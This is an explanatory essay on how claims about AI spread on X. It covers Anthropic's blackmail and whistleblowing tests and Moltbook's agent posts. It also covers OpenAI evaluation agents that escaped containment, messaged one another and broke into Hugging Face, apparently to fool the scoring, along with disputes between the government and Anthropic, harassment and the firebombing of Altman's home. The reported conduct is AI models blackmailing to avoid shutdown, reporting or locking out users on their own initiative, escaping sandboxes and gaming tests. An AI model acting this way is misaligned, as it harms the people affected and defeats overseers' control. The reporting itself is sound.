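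The blackmail story returned in February 2026, when a widely followed account posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, labelled "BREAKING". The post claimed she had "just revealed" that Claude was willing to blackmail and kill to avoid being shut down. NDTV (2026) reproduced the post, which did mention testing, but McGregor had been speaking the previous year about research that Anthropic had already published. The killing claim came from an even more contrived scenario in the follow-up study, in which an executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room and the model could cancel the call for help. NDTV described this as "planning the murder of an engineer". The old test passed as news nine months later even though Anthropic had published the context the first time and many reporters had repeated it.

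Fortune (2025) concluded that AI companies should publish more about their tests, with more explanation. It quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that people like him who need such information "are a minority in the world". But a company that publishes alarming results gets alarming headlines, which it could avoid by not running the tests. In May 2026 Anthropic blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil, and said it had changed Claude's training. Elon Musk, who has posted many warnings about evil AI, responded, "Maybe me too", according to Fortune (2026).

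### The post that Anthropic's researcher deleted

On the day of the release, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman summarized the system card in a thread on X. In one post he wrote that if Claude "thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out of the computer. Taken alone, the post seems to describe a product that spies on its customers.

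The system card had set out three conditions: the user had to be doing something flagrantly wrong, Claude needed access to a command line (a way to run programs directly), and its instructions had to include something like "take initiative". Anthropic presented this as a problem, warning that Claude might misfire if it had incomplete or misleading information and advising developers to be careful with such instructions. Bowman's thread had mentioned such instructions one post earlier.

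Austen Allred, who runs an AI training company, quoted the posts and asked, "HAVE YOU LOST YOUR MINDS?" His post got 1.1 million views. Bowman rewrote the offending post to include the conditions and deleted the original. An account called NIK then reported as breaking news that an Anthropic researcher had deleted "the tweet about dystopian Claude". That post got 1.2 million views, so the attempted correction became a second viral story. The view counts come from *Claude 4 You* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety and firmly took Anthropic's side. Allred later deleted his post, but NIK's was still up when Mowshowitz wrote.

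Bowman said that the behaviour was not a feature and was "not possible in normal usage". One man who had called for Anthropic to be shut down replied, "sorry I've already freaked out I can't process new information on this situation". VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* first called the behaviour a "feature" but corrected that in the text. It also reported that Bowman's changes had not satisfied his critics.

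The critics had some reason to be dissatisfied. In his rewritten post, Bowman called the necessary instructions "unusual but not super exotic", which is hard to reconcile with "not possible in normal usage". Developers do give AI agents a command line and tell them to act on their own. One critic, a co-founder of the AI developer Nous Research, pointed out that language models sometimes mistake a spicy mayonnaise recipe for something dangerous, and asked why anyone would want such a model to report people. Anthropic conceded much of this when it warned that the behaviour could misfire.

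But the critics were wrong to think that Anthropic had built this in, or that other models were different. Allred told a developer named Theo that getting an OpenAI model to do the same would take a lot of work. Theo said he got OpenAI's o4-mini to do it after 15 minutes, and then xAI's Grok-3-mini.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post and people may watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Within days X was full of screenshots in which agents seemed to be asking for private channels that people couldn't read. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". A science website reported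 that the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity.

Harlan Stewart, who works for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about AI risk, was one of the first people to check the claims. He traced the three most viral screenshots about private communication and found that two led to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI agents, while the third showed a post that did not exist. Karpathy, who had been accused of hype, soon agreed that much of the site was fake or written to order and called it a "dumpster fire", but he still thought that large networks of agents deserved attention.

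Even the genuine posts were weak evidence of a revolt. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. People could also get past the check meant to keep them out and post through agents' accounts. Li, a researcher, estimated that people may have influenced a majority of the active accounts, and argued that the site's religions and hostility to humans came from human direction. It is much harder to establish who was behind any particular post.

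*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents over 23 days. The busiest 1% of agents, fewer than 500, produced 76% of the content. Nearly half of the comments were greetings, promotion or filler. About a fifth of the posts were about AI agents themselves, while 63% were about other subjects such as technology and finance. Activity fell sharply after the first week of February.

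People who saw a society forming on Moltbook often said that the agents seemed to pick up ideas from one another. Dube and colleagues examined the text that OpenClaw gives an agent before it writes, which combines the owner's files, some stored notes and whatever is on the page. An agent that has just read a post about machine consciousness is likely to write another one, without learning anything lasting. The researchers also found that fear was the most common emotion in posts and comments that expressed any. They suggest that agents describe their own situation in language learned from people, who write a lot about dying.

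10a Labs, a security company, studied 228,684 posts for signs of harm and reported that 18.28% were "toxic, manipulative, or malicious". That figure could easily cause panic without a breakdown of what it includes.

| Type of post | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as flattery, appeals to fear or anti-human rhetoric | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults and hate speech | 3.7% |
| Malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords | 1.48% |
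| Harmful, but not sorted further | 0.22% |

A language model sorted the posts, and the researchers warn that it probably put too many in the manipulative group, which makes up 70% of the total. They are most confident about the 3,378 malicious posts, which a security specialist checked. Those posts are dangerous because many agents follow instructions they read and have access to their owners' files. So the serious risk on Moltbook was people attacking other people through these agents, and it got much less attention on X than the supposed conspiracy.

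Kahn argued that agents asked for private channels because science fiction, old news stories and human message boards are full of such requests. That explains Moltbook well. But he also warned that agents that learn by working together toward a goal might one day, for practical reasons, develop private ways to communicate, and something close to that happened in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

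On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that intruders had got into part of its systems earlier that week. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but it didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted the agents were its own. During a test of their hacking ability, they had found a way out of the closed environment meant to contain them and had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" on social media.

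News outlets reported in headlines that OpenAI's model "went rogue", and Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the description to the company. The word "rogue" doesn't appear in OpenAI's statement. OpenAI explains there that the models were instructed to pursue advanced attacks in the test, and that it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left some safeguards off to measure their capabilities. Someone who reads only "went rogue" may picture a model that started hacking unprompted. The models had been asked to hack, but not to leave the test or attack a real company.

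Others refused to believe that anything important had happened. *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, described replies on Bluesky that called the incident a marketing pitch. The column answered that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and that law enforcement was involved, which would be unusual for a marketing campaign. The victim also spoke first, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible.

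A more careful group of sceptics accepted that the break-in had happened but objected to how OpenAI presented it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". For Hutchins, the important fact was that OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards, contained them badly and failed to watch them. This criticism is compatible with concern about the models. Details were scarce at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

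METR published the most thorough outside check, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

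METR's report has limits too. OpenAI could remove confidential information from it, although METR wrote that it had noted any omission important to its conclusions. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read much of them. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

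None of this casts much doubt on the main facts, which the attacker and the victim both confirmed. The correction of the motive came five weeks after OpenAI's statement, and until then news coverage had carried only the version about stolen answers. Checking made most of the earlier claims smaller, but here it found hundreds of cooperating agents where Hugging Face had first described a single agent system.

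### Why corrections reach fewer people

Nobody has measured how far the claim and the correction spread in each of these cases. In a broader 2018 study, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues at MIT reported that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They studied only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, and they compared true stories with false ones rather than claims with their own corrections.

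Community Notes usually appear too late to make up for that. Suppose a post will get 1,000 reposts and already has 900 when a note appears. Even if the note cuts later reposts by nearly half, it will prevent only about 50, or 5% of the total.

Some of these posts would also have been hard to write a note for, because Allred had quoted Bowman's own words and NIK was right that Bowman had deleted them. It is much easier to write a note for a false screenshot from Moltbook.

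### Questions to ask about the next claim

Five questions would have caught most of the errors in these cases.

- Did the event happen at all? Reading the source wasn't enough for the Air Force drone. Someone had to ask the Air Force.
- Can anyone find the original? A screenshot of a post that nobody can locate, like the third one from Moltbook, is worth nothing as evidence.
- What did people tell the AI to do, and what else could it have done? Claude's testers left it two choices. OpenAI's agents could have stayed inside the test and failed it.
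- What is the percentage a percentage of? Anthropic's 84% refers to runs of one scenario, and most of the 18.28% on Moltbook belongs to the category that the researchers trusted least.
- Has anyone confirmed the claim who would rather it were false? OpenAI had to admit that it had lost control of its own models. The people behind two of the Moltbook screenshots had apps to sell.

In these cases, who profits from a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true, though many people use it as a shortcut. Anthropic's staff wanted the blackmail result to be memorable, and OpenAI may have enjoyed looking powerful in July, yet both events took place. Hamilton had nothing obvious to gain from his drone story, but the incident he described did not happen.

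## Government officials arguing about AI policy on X

In 2025 and 2026, US officials used their X accounts both to argue with AI companies and to announce decisions about them, and readers could not always tell whether a post was an argument or an order. Anthropic was the target in the two largest disputes, the first over state laws and the second over how the military may use Claude.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's answer

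In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published on October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, he wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature". Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He proposed only that companies listen more to the public, and that the public force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems.

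David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, quoted Clark's post the next day. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," he wrote (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic, as his second sentence suggests, was over state regulation. He did not dispute anything Clark had said about AI. Earlier that year the White House had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the ban as "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Anthropic then became the only major AI developer to support California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Both sides said they would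 prefer a single federal law, but Anthropic thought Congress was too slow to wait for. Sacks thought a patchwork of state rules would help China catch up. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, shared one of Sacks's posts and accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He also asked whether Sacks had "published an approach for what federal regulation of AI could look like", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025). It was a good question, because it is unreasonable to expect a company to wait for an unwritten federal plan.

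The argument soon moved away from state laws. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, describes how Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" on X. He contrasted it with unnamed developers whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Elon Musk, whose company Hoffman had left off his list of responsible developers, endorsed Sacks in one word. Hoffman said Sacks had obviously not read his post.

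On October 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement on the company's website. Some of it answered Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but much of the rest was about Anthropic's relations with the administration, including its $200 million defence agreement, an energy summit Amodei had attended with Trump, and a conservative think tank's finding that Claude was less politically biased than most rivals. 404 Media's headline, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, was unkind but mostly accurate. Sacks denied on X that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had approved Anthropic's app for government use, and said the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

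### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks's charge resembles the ethics researchers' complaint of 2023 that talk of extinction can lead to rules small competitors can't afford. Both can be true even if the people warning of danger, including Clark, aren't lying. A company known for caution can also expect lawmakers to ask its advice. If the rules resemble what it already does, they cost it little, while competitors have to change their practices. Compliance has fixed costs, and every additional state with its own law adds to them. Clark had even told his audience that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Thompson (2026) makes the related argument in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic feels free to pursue its business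 interests aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety.

SB 53 is a poor example of this, at least for start-ups, because it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Suppose that obeying a law costs any company $5 million a year. That would be 10% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $50 million, and less than 0.1% for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. Under SB 53, the start-up would pay nothing. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, and Google would pay a much smaller share than Anthropic.

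Sacks was complaining about state laws in general, though, and other states might set a lower threshold or none. Anthropic helped keep them free to do so by opposing the ten-year ban. But 99 senators voted against the ban, so Anthropic can't have been "principally responsible" for its defeat.

Anthropic's other positions could have more than one motive. Amodei wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, as did the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. Amodei also said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. A company that cared only about short-term sales would not refuse those customers, but export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

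The charge of regulatory capture looks stronger a year later, after the leak of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. He often defends Anthropic, so his criticism is hard to attribute to politics. A large company replacing many state laws with one it helped write is closer to what people usually mean by capture than a company supporting SB 53. However, the White House had also said it wanted to replace state laws with a federal one.

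Anthropic's policies overlap with its commercial interests, so legislators have reason to read its drafts sceptically. The evidence doesn't support the more serious accusation that the company stirred up fear to crush start-ups.

### The Pentagon dispute in posts

Since autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had been asking Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

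The department argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials they would need to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), defence leaders were also alarmed to discover how much they depended on Anthropic and what losing access would mean.

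Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei an ultimatum in person on February 24, 2026. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for foreign spies and other hostile actors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

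That night Michael posted about Anthropic on X six times in two hours, according to The Daily Beast, which called it a meltdown. In the most widely reported post, he said Amodei was "a liar and has a God-complex" and wanted personal control of the US military. In another, which Fortune (2026) quotes, he described the document that sets out Claude's values as a plan to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". The posts announced no decision, but they put pressure on Amodei less than a day before the deadline and publicly cast him as the one to blame.

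The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on his own network, Truth Social, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and calling its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the company had "delivered a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

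| Date | Official | What the post did |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | Sacks | Accused Anthropic of regulatory capture; no decision |
| February 26–27, 2026 | Michael | Attacked Amodei before the deadline; no decision |
| February 27 | Trump (Truth Social) | Ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| February 27 | Hegseth | Ordered the designation, which he formally made on March 3, and barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic |
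| March 2 | Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Announced that his department was obeying Trump |

Agencies acted on Trump's post the same day. The personnel office blocked Claude, and the head of the housing finance agency announced on X that it was "terminating all use of Anthropic products". Law firms warned military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred of its business customers asked the company what the orders meant for them. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI had made its own deal with his department.

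Meanwhile, Michael and Amodei were still exchanging emails, though anyone who followed the dispute only on X would have thought the talks had ended in contempt. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts made of the posts

Anthropic sued on March 9. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said that Hegseth's post was not legally binding. Axios' *Judge questions Pentagon's "troubling" Anthropic actions* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin found that "pretty surprising". Hamilton conceded that he knew of no law allowing the department to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. When Lin asked why Hegseth had written the post, Hamilton answered, "I don't know," according to Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’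 label is ‘punishing’ Anthropic*. Anthropic's lawyer noted that the concession came 25 days after the post, which many readers had presumably taken for an order.

Lin suspended the government's measures two days later. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The order also quotes the phrase "attempted corporate murder", which Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, had used in an X post and investors had repeated in a brief to the court. Lin wrote that the measures "might not be murder", but that the evidence showed they would cripple the company.

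Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. To show retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies heavily on the officials' own words as evidence of this. Trump and Hegseth had complained of "strong-arm" tactics, and Hegseth of "sanctimonious rhetoric", although the private negotiations had been polite. They had also announced the punishment before the department did the paperwork, and Lin could see no reason for that except to make an example of Anthropic.

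The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This is somewhat plausible, since Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to a contract term. But Amodei had already been arguing his case in an essay and an interview, and the records contain no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. A failed negotiation over weapons also doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude.

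Lin also had to decide whether a post could count as a final agency action, which courts can review. She held that Hegseth's sentence about contractors did, because he headed the department, had issued it in unqualified terms, and could enforce it by quietly giving contracts to other companies. She considered it "a close call" whether his order to designate Anthropic was also a final action in itself, and left that undecided because the formal designation was unlawful anyway.

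Michael answered on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", and signed off with Trump's usual "Thank you for your attention to this matter!" His claim had a legal basis, because the department had also excluded Claude under a second law, and Anthropic was challenging that exclusion in another court. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would do so, because it has reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

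### Legislators and officials abroad

Legislators also argue about AI on X. In June 2025 the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote that she had voted for the budget bill without knowing it would ban state AI laws, and would have opposed it if she had known. Democrats, including Ted Lieu of California, mocked her for not reading the bill. The Senate removed the ban four weeks later. In 2026 senators reacted publicly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and a White House official blamed "doomers" in a post about an attack.

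A dispute in India in 2024 resembled the one over Hegseth's post. After Google's chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the prime minister, Narendra Modi, the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on X that the answer had broken the law. His ministry then issued an advisory telling companies to get permission before releasing untested AI models. Start-up founders protested, and Chandrasekhar posted that the advisory applied only to large platforms, though its text had not made this clear. The ministry dropped the permission requirement less than two weeks later.

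### Quick answers and costly retreats

As India's reversal shows, arguing in public lets people who would be subject to a rule object at once, and lets a minister respond the same day. Anthropic also benefited from this in October 2025, because it knew who was accusing it and of what, and Amodei could reply with the details of SB 53. By contrast, the White House officials who complained to Semafor about Anthropic's limits on surveillance were anonymous. Posts also preserve officials' reasons in their own words, and Anthropic would have had a harder time proving retaliation without those posts.

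Taking a position in front of millions of people makes it harder to back down. Hegseth ended his post with "This decision is final." If Michael and Amodei had agreed on a contract that week, Hegseth would have had to welcome back a company he had just accused of betrayal. The department's lawyers admitted in March that nothing in the law supported his ban on contractors, but he had not withdrawn it by late August. However, something other than the posts may have prevented a deal. On March 4 the press published an internal memo in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the department of "straight up lies", and he later apologized for its tone.

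Officials' posts also made loyalty part of the argument. Hegseth promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service", and Bessent said his department's decision was made "at the direction of @POTUS". Amodei had responded to similar pressure in October by listing ways Anthropic had helped Trump. Yet one of Anthropic's main objections was technical. It said Claude made too many mistakes to be trusted with lethal force, and Hegseth's department was in a good position to check this because it tests every Claude model before using it. Amodei had explained the objection to Michael at length in a January email, but neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned it on February 27.

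## Harassment, pile-ons and threats

Hostile posts about AI range from fair criticism to death threats, and someone who receives hundreds of them at once can find it hard to tell which are dangerous.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | An objection to what someone said or did, however harsh | Thomas Bloom calling Kevin Weil's post about Erdős problems "a dramatic misrepresentation" |
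| Spontaneous pile-on | Many hostile posts from people who each reacted separately | The reaction to Sam Bowman's post about Claude, as far as anyone knows |
| Coordinated pile-on | The same, except that some of the people agreed to take part or were answering a request | A group chat that sends its members to one person's replies |
| Harassment | Repeated or invasive conduct toward a person who plainly doesn't want it | Michael Lissack's constant posts about Timnit Gebru's case and his unwanted messages to her defenders |
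| Threat | A statement that someone will be hurt | A customer telling Anthropic that he would bring his pistol to its office |

Harassment can happen without a pile-on, as when Lissack harassed someone alone, and even a pile-on by thousands of people may not involve harassment. Publishing private details may also be harassment, though people disagreed about whether Forbes did this when it identified Guillaume Verdon.

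### What would show coordination

A pile-on can happen without an organizer, though targets often suspect one because so many strangers make the same point within an hour. The For You feed can show one quote post to all of those strangers at about the same time, and many of them will think of the same obvious joke. X also pays popular accounts for attention, so several may attack the same person for money without having spoken to each other.

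The best evidence of coordination is the request itself, such as a leaked message in which someone names a target and tells people what to do. Without one, investigators can look at the timing of the replies and the accounts that sent them. If hostile replies to Ana, the researcher in the earlier example, had begun before the man with 200,000 followers quoted her, his post could not have caused them. It would also be suspicious if the same forty accounts had attacked five other people who had little in common, or if accounts opened on the same day had used the same unusual sentence. Only X could check how each person reached Ana's post, so accusations like the one about an organized campaign in September 2026 are hard to settle.

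Someone with a popular account can also cause a pile-on without asking for one. If they have seen their followers swarm the last ten people they mocked, they know what will probably happen to the next person. That makes them partly responsible, even if their followers aren't a coordinated group.

### Why one mild post each can feel like an attack

Suppose the For You feed shows the joke about Ana 400,000 times, and one time in a thousand someone responds with a reply or quote post aimed at her. She gets 400 posts, which would take her more than an hour to read at ten seconds each. Each person has written one sentence, perhaps a fairly gentle one, and would be surprised to hear it called abuse. The first few posts may tell her something useful about her thread, but the last 300 probably repeat it.

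If 1% of the 400 messages mention her employer or her home, she has four to worry about, mixed in with the jokes. She can't tell which strangers will lose interest by morning. The vast majority of people who read the joke did nothing, but she doesn't see them, so the hostility looks more widespread than it is. The total is frightening even though each sender wrote something mild.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

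Pressure on critics can also come from outside X. In early August 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, on the advocacy group Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode, which had three full-time employees, was campaigning for California's AI safety bill SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

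Calvin kept quiet until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from it. In a thread on X on October 10, he accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said it had demanded his private communications about SB 53. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, then described a similar demand. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish", but that it had asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

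Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on X the same day. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its own funding, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. Kwon also said that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that it is standard for a deputy to deliver them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on harmonizing the bill with other standards.

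Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, posted that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him using public information. He warned colleagues against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Kwon's explanation justifies asking who funded Encode, but it is a much less convincing reason to ask for Calvin's messages about a state bill, unless OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the bill too. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would hand over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI had not responded. "It's terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you," Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Goldman. Two legal demands don't amount to harassment as defined here, and nobody has proved that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone,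 but a lawful demand can still make a three-person group hesitate to criticize a company with plenty of lawyers.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Prosecutors say he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that discussed killing Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

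Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July. That month, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. Police had been looking for a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him.

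The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes six essays about extinction that the man published on Substack between January and March. In one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", he praised a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. In an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurer.

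Moreno-Gama had also joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages there in about two years, had no other involvement, and had never explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him. On the forum of a separate group, Stop AI, he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting after being told yes.

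PauseAI condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". But several users on X called the attack "justified", and one called Moreno-Gama and Mangione "heroes", Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

### The argument over blame

On the day of the attack, Altman wrote on his blog that "an incendiary article" about him had appeared a few days earlier and that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He meant a New Yorker investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 people. Mother Jones (2026) called the implied link between the article and the attack unsubstantiated, and Altman later wrote on X that "incendiary" was a bad choice of word after a tough day.

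The dates also make the link less likely. The New Yorker published its article on Monday, April 6. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel that same day, so he had probably planned the trip before he could have read the article.

On Sunday, Sriram Krishnan of the White House, who had earlier attacked the "AI safety industrial complex", wrote on X, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported that other users pointed out in reply that AI executives also warn of disaster. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

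OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected on X to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting they shouldn't express their concerns. He later said Lehane's full remarks had changed his impression. The pseudonymous "roon" put some of the blame on the industry, writing that AI companies were damaging public trust to score minor points against one another, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026).

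### Do warnings of extinction cause violence?

In American law, incitement is speech intended to cause imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Saying that AI may kill everyone within a decade falls far short of that standard, so Krishnan's critics could easily rebut the charge in its legal sense. But he may have used "incite" to mean only that such warnings make violence more likely.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has criticized these groups for years, argues in Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody mentions violence. She also points to an earlier warning sign from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had reportedly suggested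 giving up nonviolence, and Stop AI says it removed him that year.

The document Moreno-Gama allegedly carried is good evidence that fear of extinction influenced his choice of target. It is weaker evidence that he would have harmed nobody without that fear, especially if his lawyer is right about the psychosis. To show that warnings cause violence, researchers would need to compare people who read them with similar people who didn't. If five in ten million readers became violent, and three in ten million non-readers became violent for other reasons, the warnings would account for two of the five cases. Nobody has such figures, and attacks are too rare to provide them soon. An experiment could test whether reading about extinction makes people more likely to approve of violence, but few people who approve of violence ever commit it.

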